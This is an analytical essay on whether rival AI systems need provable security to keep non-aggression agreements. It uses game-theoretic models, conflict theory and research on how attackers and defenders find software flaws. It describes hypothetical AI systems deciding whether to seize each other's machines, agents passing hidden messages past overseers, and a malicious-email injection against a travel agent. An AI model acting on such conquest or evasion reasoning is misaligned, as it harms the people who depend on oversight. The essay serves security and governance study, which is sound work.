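# Whether rival AI systems need provable security to coexist stably

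## The question, and the case that proof is needed

A system is provably secure if there is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, no attacker of a given kind can break a given property of the system. Cryptographers have used such proofs for decades, and engineers have proved similar properties of a few small but important programs. Some AI researchers think advanced AI will need such proofs too. One reason they might be right is that software has flaws. AI systems with different goals could agree to leave one another alone, but a system that finds a serious enough flaw in another may no longer need the agreement. The question is whether such agreements can last only if each system is provably secure against the others, or whether something weaker is enough.

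### Two systems and an agreement

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each perhaps backed by a company or a state, divide a stock of computing power and energy and agree not to interfere with each other. They are rivals in that their aims conflict and neither controls the other. Over the next year, A may or may not find a flaw that would let it take over B's machines. B cannot tell whether A has found one, because A could search a copy of B's software without leaving a trace. A is equally uncertain about B.

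The flaw, if there is one, is a vulnerability, meaning something that lets an outsider make B do what its owner did not intend. It may lie outside the code. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a technician who resets passwords for anyone with a convincing story would count.

An exploit is a method for using a vulnerability, and developing one takes effort. A may know that B's network code mishandles long messages and still need months to work out how to use this flaw to control a machine. Having an exploit is not in itself a hostile act. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) lists defensive testing and academic research among the uses of exploits, along with operations by criminals, militaries and governments.

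Most exploits would not end the agreement between A and B. If A reads some of B's files or takes a little of its energy, B can fix the vulnerability and demand compensation, or retaliate. A decisive exploit removes B's ability to respond. It would have to reach B's backups, its weapons if it has any, and the people who could switch B off or restart it, before anyone reacted.

Two fields use "verification" for different things. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. B's engineers might prove that nobody can get into its servers without valid credentials, a requirement that *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes as quite easy to write down. Arms-control writers use the word to mean checking whether a party keeps an agreement,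 as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). "Compliance monitoring" is a clearer name for this. Passing every inspection would not show that B's software is secure, and B could run flawless software while still cheating on the division of energy.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a "yes" fits in a few lines.

1. A party that holds a decisive exploit gains by using it.
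2. Capable systems find any exploit that exists.
3. Retaliation and outside enforcement do not survive a decisive exploit.
4. Only proof rules exploits out.

Therefore stable coexistence between rival AI systems requires provable security.

Before A has an exploit, it keeps the agreement because a fight would be damaging and might go badly. Once it has one, it can take B's half as well at little risk. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the same problem between states, asking how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could feign restraint until it had overwhelming power, then break its promise. A year of good behavior by A is therefore weak evidence about what A would do with an exploit. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can shift once dominance comes within reach, so even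 sincere promises may not reassure others. This argument fails if A gains more from leaving B alone than from conquering it, for instance through trade, or if something in A's design prevents it from breaking its word.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that, without a proof of safety, malicious AIs would very likely discover the vulnerabilities and use them. The idea that capable systems will find whatever flaws exist was mostly conjecture then, but it is less so now. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

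These numbers show that a determined search can find many exploits, but not that it can find "any exploit that exists". All 948 were local privilege escalations, which give an attacker full control of a machine only if the attacker already has some access to it, so none is decisive on its own. The same run also wrote the patches for these flaws. The premise is false if some flaws can't be found by any practical search, and it matters little if B reliably finds its own flaws before A does.

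By definition, an exploit that leaves B able to retaliate is not decisive. The open question is whether a decisive exploit could exist between two well-prepared parties, and Patell and Guest are doubtful. They discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability of one state to get its way on every front indefinitely. To have it, a state must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it finds unacceptable, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions.

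Outside enforcement looks less reliable. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, expect that only the enforcement mechanisms of other systems will hold AIs to agreed rules, and point out that these mechanisms are no more trustworthy than the computers they run on. If B and the enforcer use the same operating system, one flaw may be enough to disable both. The premise would be false if B or a third party had some means of response that A's exploit could not reach.

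The argument that only proof is enough rests on the difference between checking some cases and covering all of them. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Testing a billion of them every second would take roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years. Ordinary users will rarely stumble on the one input that breaks the program, but an attacker will be looking for it. A proof can cover every input at once. Against a superintelligent adversary, Tegmark argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), "trying is not enough". The premise that only proof is enough is false if some other way of building systems also leaves no usable exploits. If proven systems can still be exploited, for example because the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes, the argument would imply that stable coexistence is out of reach even with proof.

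The argument so far has a gap, because B might contain no exploitable flaw even though nobody has proved it. A's search would then fail and the agreement would hold. Tegmark and Omohundro grant this possibility but reply that everyone would then be acting without a guarantee, on beliefs and evidence that an adversary can manipulate. So the argument works better as a claim about what the parties can know. If B cannot rule out that A holds a decisive exploit, B has a reason to strike while it still can, and the agreement can collapse even if no exploit exists. Peterson and colleagues describe the same problem between states that are designing defenses against nanotechnology. They call it a Hobbesian trap, in which nobody wants a conflict but each party has a motive to go first because it fears that another will.

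### If the flaws never go away

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), is mostly about the worry that an AI system in training could fool the helper systems people use to train and check it. But it also considers a scenario in which AI systems remain open to attack however capable they become. FAR.AI gave this scenario about one chance in three, calls it volatile, and sees three ways it might go.

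The systems might constantly exploit each other. FAR.AI expects such chaos to be bad, but adds that conflict between AI systems could resemble a forced transfer of wealth more than a conventional war, and so destroy less.

Rival AI systems might instead settle into a balance of mutual destruction, in which each holds back because the others could ruin it in return. FAR.AI considers this balance unstable, and more so in computing than with nuclear weapons. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, whereas a cyberattack costs little to mount. A missile launch also usually reveals who fired, while a cyberattacker can be very hard to identify, which makes it difficult to threaten the right party with retaliation.

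The remaining possibility is an explicit agreement not to exploit one another. FAR.AI imagines AI systems improving on ordinary arms control by rewriting themselves so that they provably cannot attack any other signatory, although it might be difficult to check that they had done so. Under this pact, A would prove that it will not exploit B's holes, whereas the four-premise argument requires a proof that B has none. The pact would defeat the premise about gain without affecting the other three.

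FAR.AI also mentions two outcomes that would remove the rivalry. One system might gain a lead so large that the others could not threaten it, or the parties might jointly build a single system that balances their wishes. For the second, it cites the Baruch Plan, the proposal to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology.

### How much proof

"Requires provable security" can mean more or less, and a good deal of the disagreement turns on how much.

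In its strongest form, the conclusion is that proof must cover everything: the hardware, the software, the parts whose behavior comes from training, and the ways all of these interact. Proving A and B secure separately would not be enough, because the proof would also have to cover the traffic between them. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents which are safe individually can combine into an unsafe system, for example by passing hidden messages that look like ordinary traffic.

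A more modest version would require proof only for some critical parts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one way to do this. Two parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the AI agent that does the work runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which controls its only channel to the outside. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the agreement. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI's reasoning or intentions. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI arranges a family's trip while the Airlock holds the family's passport. The AI receives a malicious email with instructions to have the passport sent to a stranger. There is no valid proof that sending it would comply with the agreement, so the passport is not sent.

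The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's own software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. The agent also has to run inside an Airlock, and Ciliberto and colleagues work out the construction for one agent under one contract. It would be much harder to apply to a state's most powerful AI system, running in that state's own data centers.

The weakest version requires no proof, only a low enough risk. How low depends on how long the agreement has to last. Suppose that in any year there is a chance *q* that one side gets a decisive exploit and uses it, and that the years are independent. The agreement then survives *n* years with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 1 percent, the agreement has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If *q* is 0.01 percent, the chance is 99 percent. Small losses do not matter by this standard. FAR.AI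 would call the problem solved if attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could permanently trick an AI system out of an extra 10 percent in a trade. But nobody knows how to measure *q* against an opponent more capable than any yet seen, and *q* is unlikely to stay constant while both sides improve.

### Where researchers stand

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to the strong conclusion. They hold that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling, though they would begin with nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run AI. They are writing about human control of AI, and applying their argument to rival systems is a natural extension. Peterson and colleagues also want much more secure foundations, but they allow that perfect security may be unattainable. They would layer imperfect safeguards so that each makes up for weaknesses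 in the others, and rely on many systems with different goals to keep any one of them from dominating.

Other researchers put less weight on eliminating every vulnerability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, rely on the threat of sabotage to stop any state from turning a lead in AI into permanent superiority. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, focus on credible commitments and suggest that AI agents could carry them out. They warn that the same ability could make extortion more effective and mistaken commitments irreversible. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) focuses on which arrangements can last while all the parties, human and artificial, keep adapting to each other. This adaptation poses a problem for a proof about B as it was last year, since B will have changed.

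Finally, Patell and Guest question how much assurance a rival needs. Partial reassurance may be enough to keep a state from going to war if it is unsure whether decisive superiority is possible, whether its opponent will achieve it, or whether the opponent would use it. The reassurance also need not last forever if the state expects to catch up.

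## What makes an agreement between rivals stable

No court or police force enforces the agreement between A and B, so it will last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party would make itself worse off by breaking it. A stable agreement remains self-enforcing over time. An agreement can be self-enforcing today but not next month, after one party has learned something about the other's software.

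A small model shows what the test depends on and how much the argument depends on two of its four premises: that a party holding a decisive exploit gains by using it, and that such an exploit leaves the other party unable to retaliate.

### A threshold for attack

Suppose peace is worth *c* to A in each period, say each month. A gives each month *d* times the weight of the month before, where the discount factor *d* is just below 1. Lasting peace is then worth *c* + *dc* + *d*<sup>2</sup>*c* + … = *c*/(1 − *d*).

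A can attack instead. With probability *p* the attack succeeds and A gets *W*, the value of everything that follows victory. Otherwise it fails and A gets *L*, which takes in lost trade and any retaliation. A keeps the peace as long as

*c*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Subtracting *L* from both sides and dividing by *W* − *L* gives the highest chance of success at which peace still holds:

*p*\* = (*c*/(1 − *d*) − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

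With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, peace is worth 20. If a failed attack leaves A with nothing and victory is worth 50, *p*\* is 0.4, so A attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40 percent. If victory is worth 1,000, *p*\* is 0.02, and A attacks if it thinks its chance is above 2 percent.

A's threshold for attacking falls if it fears a takeover by B. Suppose A expects a 5 percent chance each month that B will take it over and leave it with nothing. The value of peace, *V*, now satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × *V*, which makes it about 10.3. For *W* = 50, the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.21, so an A with a 30 percent chance of success now attacks when it would previously have kept the peace.

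| Circumstances | *p*\* if victory is worth 50 | *p*\* if victory is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No fear, failure leaves nothing (*L* = 0) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 5 percent fear per month, *L* = 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| No fear, failure brings heavy retaliation (*L* = −50) | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| No fear, failure costs little (*L* = 15) | 0.14 | 0.005 |

All of these thresholds are above zero, so peace can survive some chance that an attack would work, as long as that chance stays below *p*\*. This supports the idea that rivals can coexist stably without proof of security, but less strongly in the right-hand column, where the thresholds are so low that the systems would still have to be very secure.

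The premise about gain means that *W* is larger than the value of peace, which is 20. If *W* were below 20, A would keep the peace even if it were certain to win. The premise about retaliation concerns *L*, the punishment for a failed attack, and the threat of that punishment stops mattering as *p* approaches 1. If the victim could still hit back after a successful attack, *W* would be lower.

A patient, long-lived AI system has a long future to lose, but victory would also benefit it throughout that future. If the winner gets *w* every month, then *W* = *w*/(1 − *d*), and with *L* = 0 and no fear the threshold is *c*/*w*, whatever the value of *d*. Once there is fear, patience makes the agreement less stable. Raising *d* to 0.99 while keeping *w* at 2.5 a month, the value implied by the earlier *W* = 50, lowers the threshold under 5 percent fear from 0.21 to about 0.07. This is because the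 more A cares about the distant future, the more it stands to lose by leaving B able to take it over.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses two gunslingers to illustrate the weakness of repeated dealings. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Repeating the encounter doesn't help them, because strategies such as tit-for-tat, which answer a betrayal with a betrayal in the next round, require the betrayed player to survive.

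### An attacker that has tested its exploit

The probability in the formula is A's own estimate when it decides, and B's estimate will usually be different. Say B estimates that an attack by A in any given month would have a 0.02 probability of success. If A's estimate were the same, it would be far below a threshold of 0.4.

But A can often find out whether an exploit works by running it against a copy of B's software. B's 2 percent may then mean that in 98 months out of 100 A knows it has no working attack, and in the other two it knows it has one that is nearly sure to succeed. A would attack in those two months whether the threshold was 0.4 or 0.9. If the months are independent, the agreement has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 months. Stability therefore requires both a low average *p* and a low chance that *p* ever rises above the threshold.

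This is the best case for the argument that only proof is enough, but it is weaker than it looks. A copy of B's software doesn't include B's weapons or staff, which a decisive exploit also has to deal with. If A must disable ten separate systems, and each attempt has an independent 0.95 probability of working, the whole attack has about a 0.6 probability of success. With twenty systems the probability is 0.36, which is below the threshold of 0.4 but far above 0.02. These figures also depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If all twenty systems run the same software, one flaw may let A disable them all.

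### Fear of a surprise attack

The 5 percent fear in the model was an assumption. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such a fear can grow by itself between two rational parties. The version in Schelling (1980) opens with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and so on until one of them fires in self-defense.

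In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each player. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each player also has a known probability *P* of attacking without good reason, through error or irrationality. Attacking first is better only when the other player's *P* exceeds 1 − *h*.

With *h* at one half and a 20 percent chance that each side attacks irrationally, holding back is still the better choice, worth 0.64 against 0.4 for attacking. At 80 percent each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The danger either stays at its initial level or becomes a certainty, and the regress of "he thinks that I think" adds nothing to it. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell likewise found no such spiral between rational adversaries.

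Schelling's model produces a spiral when he adds imperfect alarms. An alarm can miss a real attack or react to a false one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A player that feels threatened sets its alarm to react sooner. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other player a reason to set its own alarm to react sooner too. These adjustments may level off or keep growing. Even if they level off, both players end up with more sensitive alarms than they would have chosen together. An agreement to make the alarms less sensitive is hard to enforce because neither player can see how much evidence the other will wait for.

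The reassuring part of this analysis assumes that both players know the basic probabilities. When flaws are secret they don't, because B cannot tell whether A holds an exploit. The worrying part depends on how B responds to suspicious signals. If B attacks A every time, Schelling's spiral applies, and it would run at the speed of software. If B instead disconnects its servers for an hour, a false alarm loses B an hour's work and doesn't threaten A.

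Schelling also considers a surprise attack that works only with probability *Q*. The condition for peace becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. If victory is worth twice as much as peace, no value of *P* meets this condition when surprise always works, but any *P* below 50 percent does when surprise works one time in four. A player can therefore gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise, or by paying to improve its rival's defenses. Schelling compares this to two wary partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford it. A could do the equivalent by reporting to B every flaw it finds in B's software, but B would see only the flaws A reports and have no way to count the rest.

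### Searching for flaws alarms the other side

Suspicion of this kind can arise without bad intentions. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how states that want only to keep what they have can still end up threatening one another, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

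The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When the difference is clear, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbors.

Jervis divides the question of whether offense or defense has the advantage into two parts. The first is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends, which is mostly an empirical question. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. A secret flaw in B's software strongly favors striking first. B may patch it at any time, perhaps in a routine update, without ever learning that A was relying on it, whereas a tank brigade kept in its barracks will still be there next year. Knowing about the flaw also doesn't help A block an attack from B. If A expects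 a war, it therefore has a strong reason to use the exploit early.

Telling offense from defense is even harder. A has to search for flaws to secure its own systems. If B runs the same operating system, each flaw A finds is also a way into B's systems, so the search looks the same whether A intends to defend itself or attack B. The difference appears only in what A does afterward. A can publish the flaw with a patch, which protects both systems, or it can quietly fix its own machines and keep the flaw for later, in which case B sees nothing.

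Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states usually escape the worst of it because they are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rivals do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. An AI system whose only copy runs in one data center is even less able to wait, because a single attack could destroy it.

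It can also be a problem if only one side is hard to kill. Jervis warns that a state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than the rest has a secure base from which to exploit them. The same risk appears in the threshold model. Suppose A proves its own systems secure while B's still have many vulnerabilities. A would then lose much less from a failed attack, because B could do little in return. If *L* rises from 0 to 15, A's threshold for *W* = 50 falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Provable security on one side could therefore make the agreement less stable until the other side catches up.

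### Why a better bargain may not help

If both sides lose something by fighting, they should be able to find a division of the spoils that both prefer to war. Suppose A would win a war 70 percent of the time, and fighting would make each side lose the equivalent of a tenth of the spoils. A can then expect 60 percent from a war and B 20 percent, so both do better with any division that gives A between 60 and 80 percent. Fearon asks why rational states would ever fail to reach such a deal and finds two convincing answers.

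One obstacle to agreement is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead the other about them. Before the war of 1904, Japan would have accepted a compromise with Russia, but many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

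An exploit is an extreme version of this. If A has one, it is stronger than B believes and might prefer a larger share of the energy to a war. To get that share, A has to convince B of its strength. A vague warning sounds like a bluff, but a convincing demonstration helps B find the flaw, and once B has patched it, A has nothing left to bargain with. An army, by contrast, can display its tanks without losing them.

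Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal may exist that both sides prefer to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. First-strike advantages can cause this. If A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>f</sub> when it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> when B does, no division is self-enforcing when *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the stock. Suppose war still costs each side a tenth of the stock. If A wins 55 percent of the time when it strikes first and 45 percent when it strikes second, any division giving it between 45 and 55 percent can hold. If the figures are 95 and 5, no division can hold, because A would attack if it had less than 85 percent and B would attack if A had more than 15.

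Fearon doubts that states often face the extreme case. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held strong views about the benefits of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that somebody was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had been living at peace with much the same guns and railways the year before. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make war more likely by shrinking the range of workable deals. This is less reassuring for A and B, because A may have only just found its exploit, and the two would not yet have lived at peace with it.

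Shifts in power cause a second kind of commitment problem. In one example, the stock yields one unit a month, *d* is again 0.95, and fighting a war reduces B's payoff by two units. A would win a war half the time today, but 70 percent of the time from next month on. If B fights now, it can expect 8 units. If it waits, A will be able to demand 80 percent of the stock from next month on, so B gets 4.8 units even if A gives it all of this month's unit. B does better to attack, although both sides understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy. A would like to promise not to use its future strength, but B knows the promise won't bind A. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind commitment problems generally, including those that come from first-strike advantages.

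Few shifts in power could be faster than the discovery of a decisive exploit. A's chance of winning may jump from a few percent to near certainty, then fall back when B installs an update. B might not notice either change, but it could notice that A is about to switch on a system much better at finding flaws, and that alone could be a reason to attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment problems.

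A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, as the great powers of Europe did when they let rivals take compensating territory. Exploits are unusually easy to give up, since A only has to tell B about them. Computing power is harder to give up because, like strategic territory, it can help the recipient press for more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them in this way. Similarly, if B settles a dispute by giving A some of its data centers, A can use them to search B's software for exploits faster.

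### Models of conflict between AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a family of models around timing. They ask whether a world with power-seeking artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would end up with one of them in control or with several, a question they call the polarity problem. In the simplest version, the first AGI prepares an attack as soon as it is able, and a second one, which started later, prepares a defense. The attack succeeds if

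attack time < lag time + defense time.

Both AGIs take the same time to become capable of acting, so that time doesn't affect which one wins. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 15, the leader needs a head start of more than 15 days to win.

The predictions vary widely with the inputs. If the lag is expected to last months and attack and defense to take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate at least a 92 percent chance that one AGI ends up alone. In another of their examples, with average times of 30 for attack, 15 for the lag and 3 for defense, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

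Later versions let each AGI weigh its chances and choose whether to attack, defend or do something else. The leader then nearly always attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Likewise, in the threshold model, if a failed attack is no worse than peace, *p*\* is zero and any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

Attack is less attractive when AGIs don't know which of them is ahead, and when there are many of them. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to consider that it may be behind, in which case its attack works only if attack time plus lag time is shorter than the leader's defense time. It would also be undefended while preparing the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that keeping AGIs unsure of one another's capabilities could prevent attacks. This reverses the usual advice that openness helps rivals avoid war, but they point out that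 the usual advice assumes the parties can strike bargains and keep them. When there are many AGIs, an attacker that wants sole control has to beat every one of them.

The AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model meet once, choose without seeing each other's choice, and do not negotiate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the last assumption with Fearon's reasoning that the leader would still gain by attacking after any concession from the laggard, though they accept that large gains from trade could change this. They also assume that a completed defense protects its owner against all later attacks, which is roughly what provable security is supposed to achieve. This makes their world safer than the one A and B live in. If B updates its software every week and any update may introduce a new flaw, its defense is never complete and the race starts again with each update.

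Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They model a race between states to build artificial superintelligence and grant the assumptions that make racing look necessary, namely that the winner gets a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, racing is so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, or the few people in charge of it might take over the state.

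Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each state does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. They conclude that monitoring could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

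Whether the states face a trust dilemma depends on how they rank the outcomes. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would race no matter what it expected of the other, and even perfect trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman's reasons for ranking it low mostly concern building a superintelligence. But A is already running, and using an exploit does not require it to create anything it might lose control of. If the exploit is as good as A's tests suggest, B has no time to intervene. A and B would be in a trust dilemma only if conquest were worth less to A than peace, which in the threshold model means a *W* below 20. Monitoring would also be harder, because a project to build superintelligence needs enormous data centers that satellites can see, while a search for flaws can run on computers that A already uses for other work.

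## Whether attackers or defenders gain as AI finds software flaws

A's hidden search of B's software threatens the agreement only if A finds a flaw that B has missed. B is in danger when both sides find many flaws and neither finds all of them. The argument for proof relies on the assumption that A will find a flaw B has missed, since its second premise is that capable systems find any exploit that exists. But if that premise were literally true and B were as capable as A, B would also find every flaw in its own software and could fix them all.

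The level of danger depends on the offense-defense balance, which for software means the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, though writers on the subject often treat it as fixed, as if three dollars of attack always offset one dollar of defense. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because an invader can go around it, but spending twice as much to wall the whole border may keep the invader out.

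### The usual case for each side

Attackers may gain the advantage because A needs only one way in, while B has to protect every program, machine and employee. A can also choose when to attack and use unreliable tools, whereas B can't install a hurried fix that might shut down its own power supply. Patches also take time to reach every machine. Once a software maker publishes one, A can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack any machine still running the old version.

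B has advantages too. It has its own source code, while A may have only the finished program. B can search new code before switching it on, so it gets the first chance to find any flaws. It can also remove features it doesn't need, keep critical machines off the network, or rewrite code in a language that makes certain mistakes impossible. Changes like these can eliminate a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found yet.

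*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier writers that favor attackers and nine that favor defenders. It concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall. Lohn also notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that asking who has the advantage in cyberspace makes sense only for a particular operation between particular opponents. Much depends on how well each organization manages complicated technology. Two companies can run the same programs and face very different risks because one scans for flaws continually and installs updates promptly. Slayton attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to poor management by defenders and to attackers' simpler goals,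 since they often want only to copy some files.

Causing physical damage is harder. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost them far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers spent most of the money on intelligence because they had to learn how Iran's engineers ran the centrifuges, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer. Slayton adds that both sides valued the nuclear program at far more than the operation cost either of them, so expense alone will not stop a determined attacker.

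A decisive exploit would also require a lot of knowledge of this kind. But if B runs its power stations and factories without human engineers, more of that knowledge will be stored on computers, where A might be able to read it.

### Sparse and dense flaws

A simple model shows when searching for flaws helps the defender. Suppose B's software contains *N* flaws, A and B each find *n* of them at random, and B fixes the ones it finds. Each flaw A finds has an *n*/*N* chance of being found by B too, so on average A is left with *n*(1 − *n*/*N*) flaws that B missed.

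| Flaws in B's software | Flaws each side finds | Flaws A holds that B missed | Chance that A holds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99 | about 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 50 | almost 50 | almost 100% |

Flaws are dense if there are far more of them than anyone finds, as in the bottom row. B's 50 fixes then barely reduce A's stock, and if both sides search ten times as hard, A's stock grows from almost 50 to 475. Flaws are sparse if a search can find nearly all of them. With 100 flaws, A's stock peaks at 25, when each side has found half, and shrinks as they search further.

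Garfinkel and Dafoe derive the same pattern from a version of this model in which the two sides can put in different amounts of effort. They call it offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can eventually hold the whole front. This pattern suggests that, all else being equal, better automated tools would help attackers at first. But Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, because the tools may also lead both sides to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. In the long run, defenders would gain decisively if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

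Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the attacker's success by the number of flaws it holds. But if A needs only one flaw to win, the right-hand column matters more, and it is much less encouraging. Two sides that find equally many flaws at random will almost never find exactly the same ones, so A almost certainly holds a flaw that B has missed until B has found them all. A defender that finds 99 percent of its flaws is then hardly better off than one that finds half, as one would expect from the premise that only proof is enough.

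This conclusion assumes that the two searches are equally thorough and independent, and that a single flaw is enough for an attack. Suppose B, with its source code and head start, finds 99 of the 100 flaws, while A finds 10. The chance that A has the one B missed is then 10 percent. If an attack has to get through three separate layers of defense, each with these odds, A's chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. If A and B use similar AI models, they will also tend to notice the same flaws. If they found them in exactly the same order, A would never have one that B had missed.

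The model also leaves out new flaws. Suppose B's updates introduce ten a month. If each one stays open for three years on average, about 360 will be open at any time. If B finds and fixes each one within a day, the average number open falls to about a third, so B has none open most of the time. When there is one, A has only a day to find it and build an attack. A defender that keeps changing its software can therefore still be fairly safe if it finds and fixes flaws quickly.

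Protecting B's staff from fraudulent messages is more like missile defense than like fixing flaws in code. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast the two, since in missile defense every interceptor may miss. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through, and the defender never covers everything. Similarly, if each fraudulent message has a 1 percent chance of fooling someone, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. B would do better to change its procedures so that no single employee's mistake can let A in.

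### What researchers found before AI could do the searching

In the 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether years of patching made software safer. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* examined public records of flaws and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stayed constant over time. If it did, flaws were so dense that finding and fixing them did little to reduce the number available to attackers.

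Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the source code to find when each had first appeared. Of the 140, 87 were already in the version released at the start of the study. Finding half of those original flaws took at least 2.6 years. But reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered after seven and a half years.

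Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. This supports the idea that flaws can run out, but so slowly that B would be exposed for years.

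RAND's 2017 study examined a private collection of exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The chance that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw was about 5.7 percent a year, so a party hoarding 50 of them could expect others to expose about three in the first year. RAND concluded that keeping flaws secret might be reasonable for a party that wanted both to defend itself and to attack others.

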